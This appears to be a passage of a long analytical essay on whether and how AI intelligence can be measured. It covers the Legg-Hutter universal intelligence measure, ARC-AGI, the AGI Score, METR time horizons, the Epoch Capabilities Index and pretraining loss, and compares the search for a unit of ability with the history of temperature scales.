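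The weighting also protects the measure from David Wolpert and William Macready's "no free lunch" theorem. According to this theorem, all methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. Suppose agents have to predict three bits and all eight sequences count the same. Whatever an agent predicts, it gets 1.5 bits right on average. Legg and Hutter answer that the theorem doesn't apply because their environments don't count equally. They are right, but this means that one agent can be more intelligent than another only relative to a view about which environments matter more.

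In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard applies the point to Earth. He observes that agents that start with knowledge of this planet do better here than AIXI, and that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. He cites Hutter's proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no agent can beat it in one environment without doing worse in another. A year later, Leike and Hutter showed that every agent is Pareto optimal, because for any agent there are environments that reward exactly its choices and punish any others.

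### Attempts at a usable test

The first practical test in this tradition, the C-test, predates the formula. Hernández-Orallo built it in the late 1990s from series such as a, d, g, j, where the next letter is m. He graded the series by Levin's Kt, the measure used in universal search. Unlike K, Kt can be computed by a program. He used only series with one pattern much simpler than the alternatives, so that the answers depended less on the reference machine. People's scores on the C-test correlated highly with their scores on an IQ test. In 2003, Pritika Sanghi and Dowe showed that a specialised program could do reasonably well on some typical IQ tests, so success on such series could not be evidence of general intelligence.

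The anytime intelligence test, which Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed in 2010, uses interactive environments instead. In one example, a chimpanzee sees a ball in one of three cells and gets a banana for pressing the matching button. The test leaves out environments in which an agent's actions have no effect on its reward. It limits the number of interactions and counts an environment's slowest response time as part of its complexity. Otherwise, a short program that took a year to respond would count as a simple task. The difficulty adapts to the examinee, and the examiner can stop at any time, though the estimate improves the longer the test runs. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe intended the test for systems of any kind and speed, including ones more intelligent than people.

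Legg and Veness stayed closer to the original formula. They generated random bits until they had a complete program, and used that program as an environment. Each extra bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so simple environments come up more often and the score is just the average reward. The programs were in BF, a language with eight symbols, and Legg and Veness added a ninth for randomness. They discarded the roughly 10 per cent of programs that needed more than 1,000 steps of computation per turn. They also ran each program twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

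They had to choose a reference machine, and they describe which tasks different choices would favour. A language like Lisp would give more weight to tasks involving lists, and one like Prolog to tasks with logical rules. A machine that closely resembled the real world would make the test a simulation of reality, with each challenge about as likely as it is in life. That test would be the most relevant but also much harder to build, so they settled for a very simple machine. Some later proposals use a language model instead.

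Both tests could in principle measure an agent that surpasses everyone involved, because each environment does its own scoring, without an answer key or a human marker. Legg and Veness write that the framework covers practically any problem, including writing an award-winning novel. But random BF programs will practically never include one that can judge novels, so somebody would have to write that program, and the measure doesn't show how.

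### Universal AI and the dispute over general intelligence

The measure now serves mainly as a theoretical reference point. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, describe a continuum of intelligence with AIXI, or Universal AI, at its upper end. They place AGI at about the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. They say that they do not use the Legg-Hutter score literally, and they define AGI and superintelligence by comparison with people. The formula therefore supplies the idea of a scale and its upper end, but does not define the levels below.

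Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters for a system that has to be useful in ours. AIXI is not computable, so it cannot be part of any environment it considers. It therefore cannot represent itself or another AIXI as part of the world, though recent work extends the theory to such cases. Genewein and colleagues caution that AIXI is a method of learning, so its counterpart in current AI is a language model's architecture and training procedure. A trained model should be compared with an AIXI that has had the same data.

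In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis publicly disputed whether anything below AIXI deserves to be called general. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes both. LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to humans. For example, he said, people play chess badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to explore many lines of play. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

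Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns, as the no-free-lunch theorem suggests. He called a system "general" if its architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considered both brains and AI foundation models approximately general in this sense. He also found it more remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess than that they play it imperfectly. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun wants to replace the AGI concept with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence"*, a paper LeCun later co-wrote calls AGI a flawed concept and proposes that alternative.

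Hassabis and LeCun largely disagree about the meaning of a word, since both accept that finite systems specialise. Hassabis's definition is of little use for measurement, because a system that needs a billion years to learn something meets it as well as one that needs an afternoon. The Legg-Hutter score distinguishes between these systems, at least in environments where early rewards make up most of the total. LeCun's chess example is weak evidence by the same standard, because failure at one complex task barely lowers an agent's score. A person's score would depend mainly on how well they did in a great many simple, unfamiliar environments. Legg and Hutter thought that people would do well in the very simplest ones but were unsure about the rest, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. They suggested that a person's score might not be far above that of some learning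 algorithms.

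## Tests offered as proof of general intelligence

Nobody can calculate the Legg-Hutter score, so the tests of general intelligence in use compare AI with people. Claim (c) is that passing a perfect test would prove general intelligence. The ARC-AGI puzzles and the AGI Score are two prominent attempts to test intelligence as a whole. Claim (d) is instead that the breakdown of such tests would prove general intelligence.

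### ARC-AGI and the efficiency of learning

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, rather than as skill itself. An ARC Prize interview in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel* illustrates the difference with programs that are enormously skilled at chess and Go but can't learn English. Chollet published his definition with a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes this set and its two successors.

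Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The rule might be to delete every shape except the largest and turn that one red. The examinee must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Marking is easy because whoever made the puzzle chose the rule, so a program can compare the answer with the expected grid cell by cell. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old puzzles should not help.

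Chollet also argues that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. So the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, makes a new version of the test whenever AI catches up with the old one. The early results in the table come from the foundation's paper and *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, and the recent ones come from ARC Prize's results page and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

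| Version | An early score | Best score by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | about 20% (winner of the 2020 contest) | 98.5% (several models) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 3% (OpenAI's o3, April 2025) | 95.8% (OpenAI's GPT-6.2) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, at launch) | 100% (GPT-6.2 Astra), or 81.2% (Claude Fable 5.2) in the standard setup |

The first version of ARC-AGI lasted longest. OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent on it in December 2024, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Four months later, the released version of o3 scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-2, which uses the same kind of grid but has rules that take several steps to work out.

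The foundation describes all three versions as fully solvable by humans, meaning that its testers as a group could solve every task. Two people tried the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97 and 98 per cent, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) counts the test as fully solved because at least one of them solved each task. At least two people solved each ARC-AGI-2 task, but the average person scored 60 per cent, far below GPT-6.2.

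ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. For each completed level, the score is

(human actions / AI actions)²

so an AI that takes 20 actions where people need 10 gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and a game's score stops at 100 per cent.

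ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in one run the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The run scored 98.6 per cent. A future system could score at most 1.4 points more, even if it needed only a tenth as many actions as a person, so the test can hardly measure anything beyond this level.

The score also measures only one kind of efficiency, leaving out computing, money and everything the model learned before the game began. The same run cost about $315 per game, whereas the foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per attempt plus a $5 bonus for each game they completed. Prior experience matters a great deal under Chollet's definition, but the number of moves in a new game doesn't measure it.

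### What can raise or lower an ARC score

GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on how the foundation ran it. Its best score was 62.7 per cent in the standard setup, where a model carries forward only the notes it selects. It reached 99.9 per cent when the software also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves. OpenAI reports in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, scored three times as high once it could retain its reasoning and condense long records. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first.

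The setup can change which model scores higher. GPT-6.2 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.2 100 per cent to 97.7 per cent when each model keeps its reasoning, but loses 70.3 per cent to 81.2 per cent in the standard setup.

Lukas Donkers, a developer of the ARC-AGI-3 games, says in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that saturating the benchmark wouldn't mean AGI had arrived, but that an unsolved ARC-AGI-3 gives strong grounds for thinking it hasn't. The second claim is weaker than it sounds, since GPT-5.6 scored low partly because it lost its reasoning after every move. The foundation replies that a real AGI should manage with notes alone. That requirement is reasonable, but it means the test partly measures note-taking.

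A high score can mislead too. The foundation believes that developers, deliberately or not, trained their models on huge numbers of puzzles resembling those in the first two versions. A developer can have a model generate new puzzles, solve them, check the solutions by program and train on the reasoning that worked. This is an example of claim (a), because the practice depends on a perfect checker that takes little compute to run. As evidence of such training, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper cites Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model was given grids of numbers with no mention of ARC or colours, yet in its reasoning it matched 3 to green and 6 to magenta, as ARC puzzles do. This shows that the model knew the puzzle format well, but it doesn't show how much of its score came from practice.

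Other systems owe their scores to openly disclosed preparation. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry to the 2026 contest in which several agents write and test a program for each puzzle and another revises their answers. It scored 87.2 on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, which Frieder attributes to many separate choices of design and training. Much of the intelligence behind such a score therefore comes from the builder. Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.7 per cent on the same leaderboard. This is more than ten times o3's score in 2025, though o3 could write essays and computer programs and a model that small almost certainly can't.

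For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation keeps most of the games private and makes them unlike the public ones, and its official leaderboard excludes systems prepared for the test. The foundation still does not regard GPT-6 Astra as AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which the real world often lacks.

Chollet's criterion is more demanding than any of his tests, because AI meets it only when nobody can devise a task that is easy for people but hard for AI. One such task shows that AI has not met the criterion, but passing a test cannot show that it has, since someone may devise another task later. ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, is supposed to require new ideas. If ordinary people cannot produce them either, an AI's failure will not count under the criterion, which covers only tasks that are easy for people.

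### The AGI Score

The foundation says that passing its test does not prove AGI. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim that full marks on their test would prove it. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its cognitive abilities. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed through more than a century of Spearman's kind of analysis. Each ability is worth 10 points and is tested with tasks adapted from human psychological tests.

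| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to retain what one has recently learned. A system with none of it and full marks for everything else would score 90 per cent. It could give brilliant advice for an afternoon, but someone would have to explain the job to it again every morning. A well-educated person born deaf might also score about 90, losing points only under auditory processing, and would be no less intelligent. The two totals are similar because Hendrycks and colleagues gave every ability the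 same weight to reward breadth. A reader needs the ten separate scores to tell the cases apart.

The scale also stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had all 10 points for mathematics in 2025. In 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and a system that could do this alone would get the same 10 points. Hendrycks and colleagues chose this limit because they wanted to define human-level AI, so their score doesn't show how to measure a system that is better than its examiners.

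Human tests can also miss gaps in a machine's abilities. A short test works on people partly because their abilities tend to go together, as Spearman found with his schoolchildren, so a few results are a guide to the rest. Nobody needs to check whether an adult who can do calculus will remember the conversation tomorrow, but GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing memories. Psychologists also found their list of abilities by studying how people differ, which can overlook an ability that every person has and a machine may lack.

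### Can there be an AGI benchmark?

On a podcast by Epoch AI, a research organisation that builds AI benchmarks, the host asked whether there could be a benchmark that would guarantee that any system trained to get full marks on it was AGI. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, thought one could at least combine a great many benchmarks, at great expense. He considered it more important to know how well an AI generalises, meaning whether its success at one task is strong evidence of success at another, as it is to some extent with people. He suggested giving an AI whichever new video game was currently popular.

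His colleague Tom Adamczewski doubted that this would reveal much. He argued that generalisation may be many different things, and that doing well at a new game might be little evidence of how the system would do as a temporary office worker. He didn't find the term AGI very useful, because AI could transform the economy while still being poor at some things people do. He would rather decide which abilities matter most and build a benchmark for each.

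In his reply, Burnham proposed a better test than the video game. An evaluator could keep two unrelated benchmarks secret, one of dull office work and one of games, and see whether scores on both rose together. Training aimed at one would not explain a rise in the other. He immediately saw that the test could fail if a developer happened to buy training material resembling one of the secret benchmarks. The method still comes closer to the evidence required for claim (c) than a single high score does, because it checks for the connection between abilities that testers take for granted in humans.

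Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, found little sign that models with higher scores on the first two ARC-AGI versions did better on other measures. They compared those scores with ratings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and with results on question answering, extracting information from text and programming. Models that did better on ARC-AGI were often no better at the rest. The evidence is limited because LMArena records which answers people prefer, which may not be the correct ones, and because in 2025 even o3 scored near zero on ARC-AGI-2, which left little room for scores on that test to vary with other results.

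Dhar and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence, and first define generality as average performance over a range of tasks. This definition shares a problem with the Legg-Hutter measure, which is that someone has to decide how much each task counts. An average also doesn't show which tasks a system can solve. Suppose tasks range evenly in difficulty from 0 to 10. One system solves everything up to 5 and nothing harder, while another solves half the tasks at every level. Both average 50 per cent, but a task's difficulty predicts success only for the first system.

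They therefore also measure how widely a system's successes spread over the levels of difficulty, and call the inverse of this spread its generality. By their formula, the first system is twice as general as the second, but a system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond is about eleven times as general as the first. The measure describes how regular a system's successes are, so it is informative only alongside a measure of the tasks' difficulty.

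### Pesce's argument from failing tests

Pesce offers claim (d) as a way around these problems. In his view, tests of both people and AI fail because intelligence does not divide easily into measurable parts, scores saturate, and every measure becomes a target. He cites a recent case from Brown University, where Roberto Serrano's economics students averaged 96 out of 100 on a take-home midterm and 48 on the in-person final. Of the 27 who skipped the final, 22 had perfect midterm scores.

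The argument works only if general intelligence best explains these failures, but each has a more ordinary explanation. Training data explains MMLU's failure, as Pesce himself says. A lookup table containing the answers would also have saturated MMLU without being intelligent. Measures of other things go wrong in much the same way when they become targets. A hospital, for example, can shorten its waiting list by making it harder to join. The Brown results suggest that AI can do well on an economics midterm, but they concern one subject, and the exam failed because the professor couldn't tell who had written the answers.

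The third explanation is that nobody has defined intelligence well enough to measure it. Dhar and colleagues argue this, and Pesce's own remarks on psychology suggest something similar. But a vague concept is hard to measure whether or not the thing being tested has it. People would also struggle to agree on a test of wisdom, but that would not show that the examinees were wise. Not everyone accepts that the study of human intelligence has failed, either. Hendrycks and colleagues call the theory behind their score the most empirically validated model of human cognition.

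Pesce makes a stronger case when he says that the only way left to find out whether a model can do a job is to give it the job. Epoch tried this in November 2026. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that top its index of AI capabilities. One employer's tasks don't settle whether these models are AGI, and few people could do every job either. But Epoch could still tell good work from inadequate work, so the evaluation of capable AI has not failed in the way claim (d) requires.

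### Passing a test and having the ability

How much a pass proves depends on how often systems without general intelligence also pass. Suppose that one in ten of the systems taking a test is generally intelligent, and that nine in ten of those pass. If only one in a hundred of the others passes, a system that passes has a 91 per cent chance of being generally intelligent. Now suppose developers learn to train for the test, so that half of the others pass. The probability falls to 17 per cent, although the questions and the pass mark are the same.

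No system without general intelligence could pass a perfect test, so claim (c) is true almost by definition. To know that a real test was perfect, its makers would have to rule out every way of passing without general intelligence, including ways nobody has thought of yet. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this problem by defining AGI as full marks on their tasks, so no system can pass without being AGI. But under that definition, calling a system AGI implies only that it can do those tasks, and anyone who wants to know what it will do with a different one still has to test it.

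## Task hours, ratings and indices as units of ability

GPT-5 scored 57 on the AGI Score and GPT-4 scored 27, but it would be odd to conclude that GPT-5 is 2.1 times as intelligent. That claim needs a unit, an amount of ability that is the same everywhere on the scale. The lack of a unit matters most for systems that surpass their judges, because people will want to know how much better these systems are than any person.

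### The argument that intelligence has no unit

Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that comparing is more basic than measuring. If people can measure a property, they can compare any two things that have it, but the reverse does not follow.

One obstacle is that the order may be partial, with some pairs left unranked. Suppose system A is better at mathematics, system B is better at remembering instructions, and both beat system C at everything. A and B are more capable than C, but neither is more capable than the other until someone decides how much each ability counts. Wang expects only a partial order even among versions of NARS, the reasoning system he works on, because which version is better may depend on the task. The other obstacle is that even a complete order is only an ordinal scale, which has no unit.

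Wang also regards intelligence as the rate at which a system acquires skills, which is close to Chollet's definition. This makes the lack of a unit more serious, because a rate of improvement is a difference in skill divided by time, and two rates can be compared only if a given difference in skill means the same at every level.

He uses a percentile instead, so a system more intelligent than 90 per cent of the systems compared with it scores 90. That score is only a rank, and it can change when somebody adds systems to the comparison.

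The paired-comparison formula seems to do better, because a gap of 1 between two ratings always means a 73 per cent chance of winning. But take three players rated 0, 1 and 2, and replace each rating r with a strength of e^r. The strengths are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and a player's chance of winning is now

own strength / (own strength + opponent's strength)

The best player beats the middle one with a probability of 7.4 / (7.4 + 2.7), or 73 per cent. The middle player beats the weakest with a probability of 2.7 / (2.7 + 1), also 73 per cent. The best beats the weakest 88 per cent of the time. The ratings give the same three probabilities, so no results could favour one scale over the other. Yet the two steps are equal in ratings, while in strengths the step from weakest to middle is 1.7 and the step from middle to best is 4.7. The games can show that the odds are equal, but treating equal odds as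 equal steps in ability is a choice.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their ability in human working time. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe how METR calculates time horizons. The version they examined has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, each with a program that marks the result. METR paid engineers to attempt the tasks, typically about four per task, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each AI system then attempted the same tasks several times, but the time it took doesn't affect the result.

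METR then fits a curve to each system's successes and failures. If p is the chance of completing a task that takes people t minutes, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

This is the logistic formula again, with the logarithm of human time as the task's difficulty. Suppose the best fit for some model is α = 3 and β = 0.5. For a 64-minute task, log₂(t) is 6, so the right-hand side is 0 and the model has a 50 per cent chance of success. Its horizon is therefore 64 minutes. The chance is 73 per cent for a 16-minute task and 27 per cent for a 256-minute task.

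GPT-4's horizon is about 4 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. From 2019 to 2025, the longest horizon doubled a little less than twice a year.

An hour is a good unit of task length but a strange unit of ability. Measured in hours, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 was larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. The same step was only 1.3 doublings, compared with 6.2 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. Doublings seem more reasonable, and people rely on them when they plot horizons on a logarithmic chart. Measuring in doublings assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount.

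Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption by allowing the relation between human time and difficulty to follow a curve. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were only slightly harder for AI. A rise in the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller gain in ability than a rise from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold. Their curves also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's method did, especially for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

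They also estimated each system's ability without converting it to time. After rescaling, these ratings nearly matched the horizons on METR's chart. The chart may therefore be a better measure of how systems performed on this set of tasks than of the hours shown on its axis.

The hours also depend on who did the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that an error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all the horizons by the same number doesn't affect how fast they grow. But if METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers, the doubling time could be wrong too.

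### Where the tasks run out

According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less. A model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds at nearly all of them, so its score depends on a few long tasks. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for an earlier group of leading models, many of them in cybersecurity and machine learning, areas developers were already training for. Succeeding at one or two more of those tasks would have lengthened a model's horizon considerably.

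The longest task that Nguyen and Fithian analysed took 30 hours, and METR's old time horizon chart ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that require judgment. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at judgment than at programming. When one task required models to design new evaluations of AI, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

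A task has a human completion time only if somebody can finish it, and using longer tasks only postpones this more basic limit. The Riemann hypothesis was posed in 1859, and after more than a century without a proof, nobody could say how many hours one would take, only that it would take more than mathematicians had already spent. METR already uses expert estimates instead of measured times for 29 per cent of its 228 tasks, in some cases because too few people succeeded. If a system did what no person can do, its time horizon would be based entirely on such estimates.

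### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale for comparing models over time, without using the time humans take to complete tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published by Anson Ho and colleagues in December 2025, sets out the method. The method addresses a shortage of benchmarks that cover both old and new models. Developers rarely run old models on new tests, and new models saturate old tests.

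The index treats each benchmark as a single question in item response theory. A model has a capability C, and a benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, which describes how sharply it separates better models from worse ones. The model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Suppose every slope is 1. On an old benchmark, model A scores 50 per cent and model B scores 88 per cent, which puts B two units above A. On a harder benchmark, B scores 27 per cent and model C scores 73 per cent, which puts C two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, although no benchmark has tested both. The real calculation fits all the models and benchmarks together, then puts the results on a scale with an arbitrary zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on this scale in November 2025, with an interval from about 152 to 158.

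As with Elo ratings, only differences on this scale are supposed to be meaningful. Epoch AI relies on them in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the acceleration beginning in April 2024. METR's horizons also began to grow 40 per cent faster that year.

Whether progress really sped up depends on the slopes. If the harder benchmark in the example had a slope of 2, the rise from 27 to 73 per cent would represent one unit instead of two, and C would be only three units above A. The fitting program has to estimate every slope from the same scores it uses to estimate capability. It also assumes that every benchmark follows the same type of S-shaped curve. A different type of curve could fit the scores about as well and put the models at different distances from one another.

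The choice of benchmarks matters too. The change in 2024 came around the time developers began training models to reason by reinforcement learning, which works best in mathematics and programming because a program can check the answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. METR's horizons provide only limited confirmation because they also come mainly from software tasks that a program can mark.

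### Training compute

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model, has a true zero and a unit that nobody disputes. The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed it in 2023 as a local unit of intelligence. It works quite well for comparing models built to the same recipe, because ten times the compute reliably produces a better model.

A unit of ability based on compute would need a date, as prices do when there is inflation, because algorithms improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates, which suggest that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. If it halves every six months, a developer can match a model's performance two years later with a sixteenth of the operations.

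The strongest evidence that training compute is an unstable unit of ability comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he puts most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10^26 operations. These included some of the most capable models in the world at the time, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Outsiders had usually overestimated the models' compute, so the unit is also hard for them to measure.

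Even at one date, the advantage of one training recipe over another, measured in compute, depends on the scale of training. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments comparing the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. At 10^15 operations, switching to the Transformer was equivalent to using six times the compute. At 10^17 it was equivalent to using 28 times the compute, and extrapolating to the amount used in 2017 gives about 91 times.

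Compute also leaves out the training data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 operations, better data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute and better models a 3.7-fold increase. They judged whether two models were equally good by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, and a different set of benchmarks might have given other figures. Expressing ability in operations therefore requires measuring it some other way first.

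A developer can avoid the exchange rate by measuring what the compute achieved. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that AI companies compare models by pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text after the first stage of training. This loss is equivalent to the space the model would need to store the text in compressed form, so it can be given in bits, which have a true zero. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for recent models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025.

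Kaplan objects that loss does not measure anything a model learns in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) compares the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
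| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss but are 15.5 points apart on the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss barely distinguishes GPT-4 from GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He adds that loss values depend on the data and on how a model splits text into fragments. OpenAI and Anthropic each test on their own code, so outsiders can compare only the trends.

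### Can agreement supply the unit?

Like test marks, task hours, ratings and indices each measure something connected with capability, but nobody knows how to convert those measurements into capability itself. A chart of horizons in hours curves steeply upwards, while a chart of the index rises in nearly straight lines, though both describe roughly the same models. Unless equal distances on the axis represent equal gains in capability, the shape of the curve can't show whether progress is steady or explosive.

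Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues reply in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) that people have always made units by agreement. The metre was originally one ten-millionth of the distance from the North Pole to the equator, and James Watt introduced horsepower to compare the power of very different machines. Elija Perrier, who has outlined a measurement theory for AI, similarly argues that what counts as capability depends on the operations and scales people choose to measure it.

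Romero and colleagues propose a unit based on how rare an ability is. If a proportion p of the world's population could do a task, its level is −log(p). With logarithms to base 10, a task everyone can do is at level 0, one a tenth of people can do is at level 1, and one a hundredth can do is at level 2. Nobody can test the whole world, so a language model estimates p from the results of existing tests, such as the international school tests PISA and TIMSS. Each of 18 kinds of ability and knowledge has its own scale.

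This would make "above human level" more precise, but a rare ability is not necessarily a difficult one. Speaking a language with 800 speakers would be at level 7, even though every child in the village speaks it. The scale also ends at 9.9, the level of a task that exactly one of the about eight billion people alive can do. A task that nobody can do has no level, so the scale cannot measure abilities that surpass everyone's.

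The metre is also a weaker precedent than it seems. People set its length by agreement, but two metres are twice as long as one regardless of what anyone agrees. Anyone can check this by laying two metre-long rods end to end, whereas there is no known way to combine abilities to check that one is twice as great as another.

Temperature is a fairer comparison, because nobody can add temperatures like that either. Combining two cups of water at 20 degrees gives water at 20 degrees. Early instruments showed only that one thing was hotter than another. In the eighteenth century, instrument makers agreed to use the freezing and boiling points of water as fixed points and divided the interval between them into equal parts. But when a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer marked in the same way reads about 44, and one filled with water reads about 26. They disagree because each scale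 divides the expansion of its own liquid into equal steps, and agreeing on the fixed points doesn't show which scale is right.

Two developments settled how temperature should be measured. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault compared thermometers of the same type. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers agreed closely even when they held air of different densities. Then William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, defined temperature by the work an ideal heat engine could do, which doesn't depend on any particular substance. His 1848 and 1854 scales differ by a logarithm, just as ratings differ from strengths. Both scales were consistent, but physicists kept the second, which closely matches the air thermometer and makes the gas laws simple.

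The history supports Romero and colleagues up to a point, since even the final choice was partly a convention. But by then experiments and a theory had ruled out most of the other scales, and physicists were choosing between two. Measures of AI have not reached that stage. Loss and the capabilities index rank GPT-4.5 and o3 in opposite orders. METR's horizons and Epoch's index agree better, but like two mercury thermometers in the same glass, they are not fully independent, because they rely on similar tasks.

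The case for a unit of ability would be stronger if measures built from unrelated tasks agreed on the size of the steps, or if one scale made the laws of AI progress simpler. Loss is the most promising scale for such laws because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but it doesn't show what the model will be able to do. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

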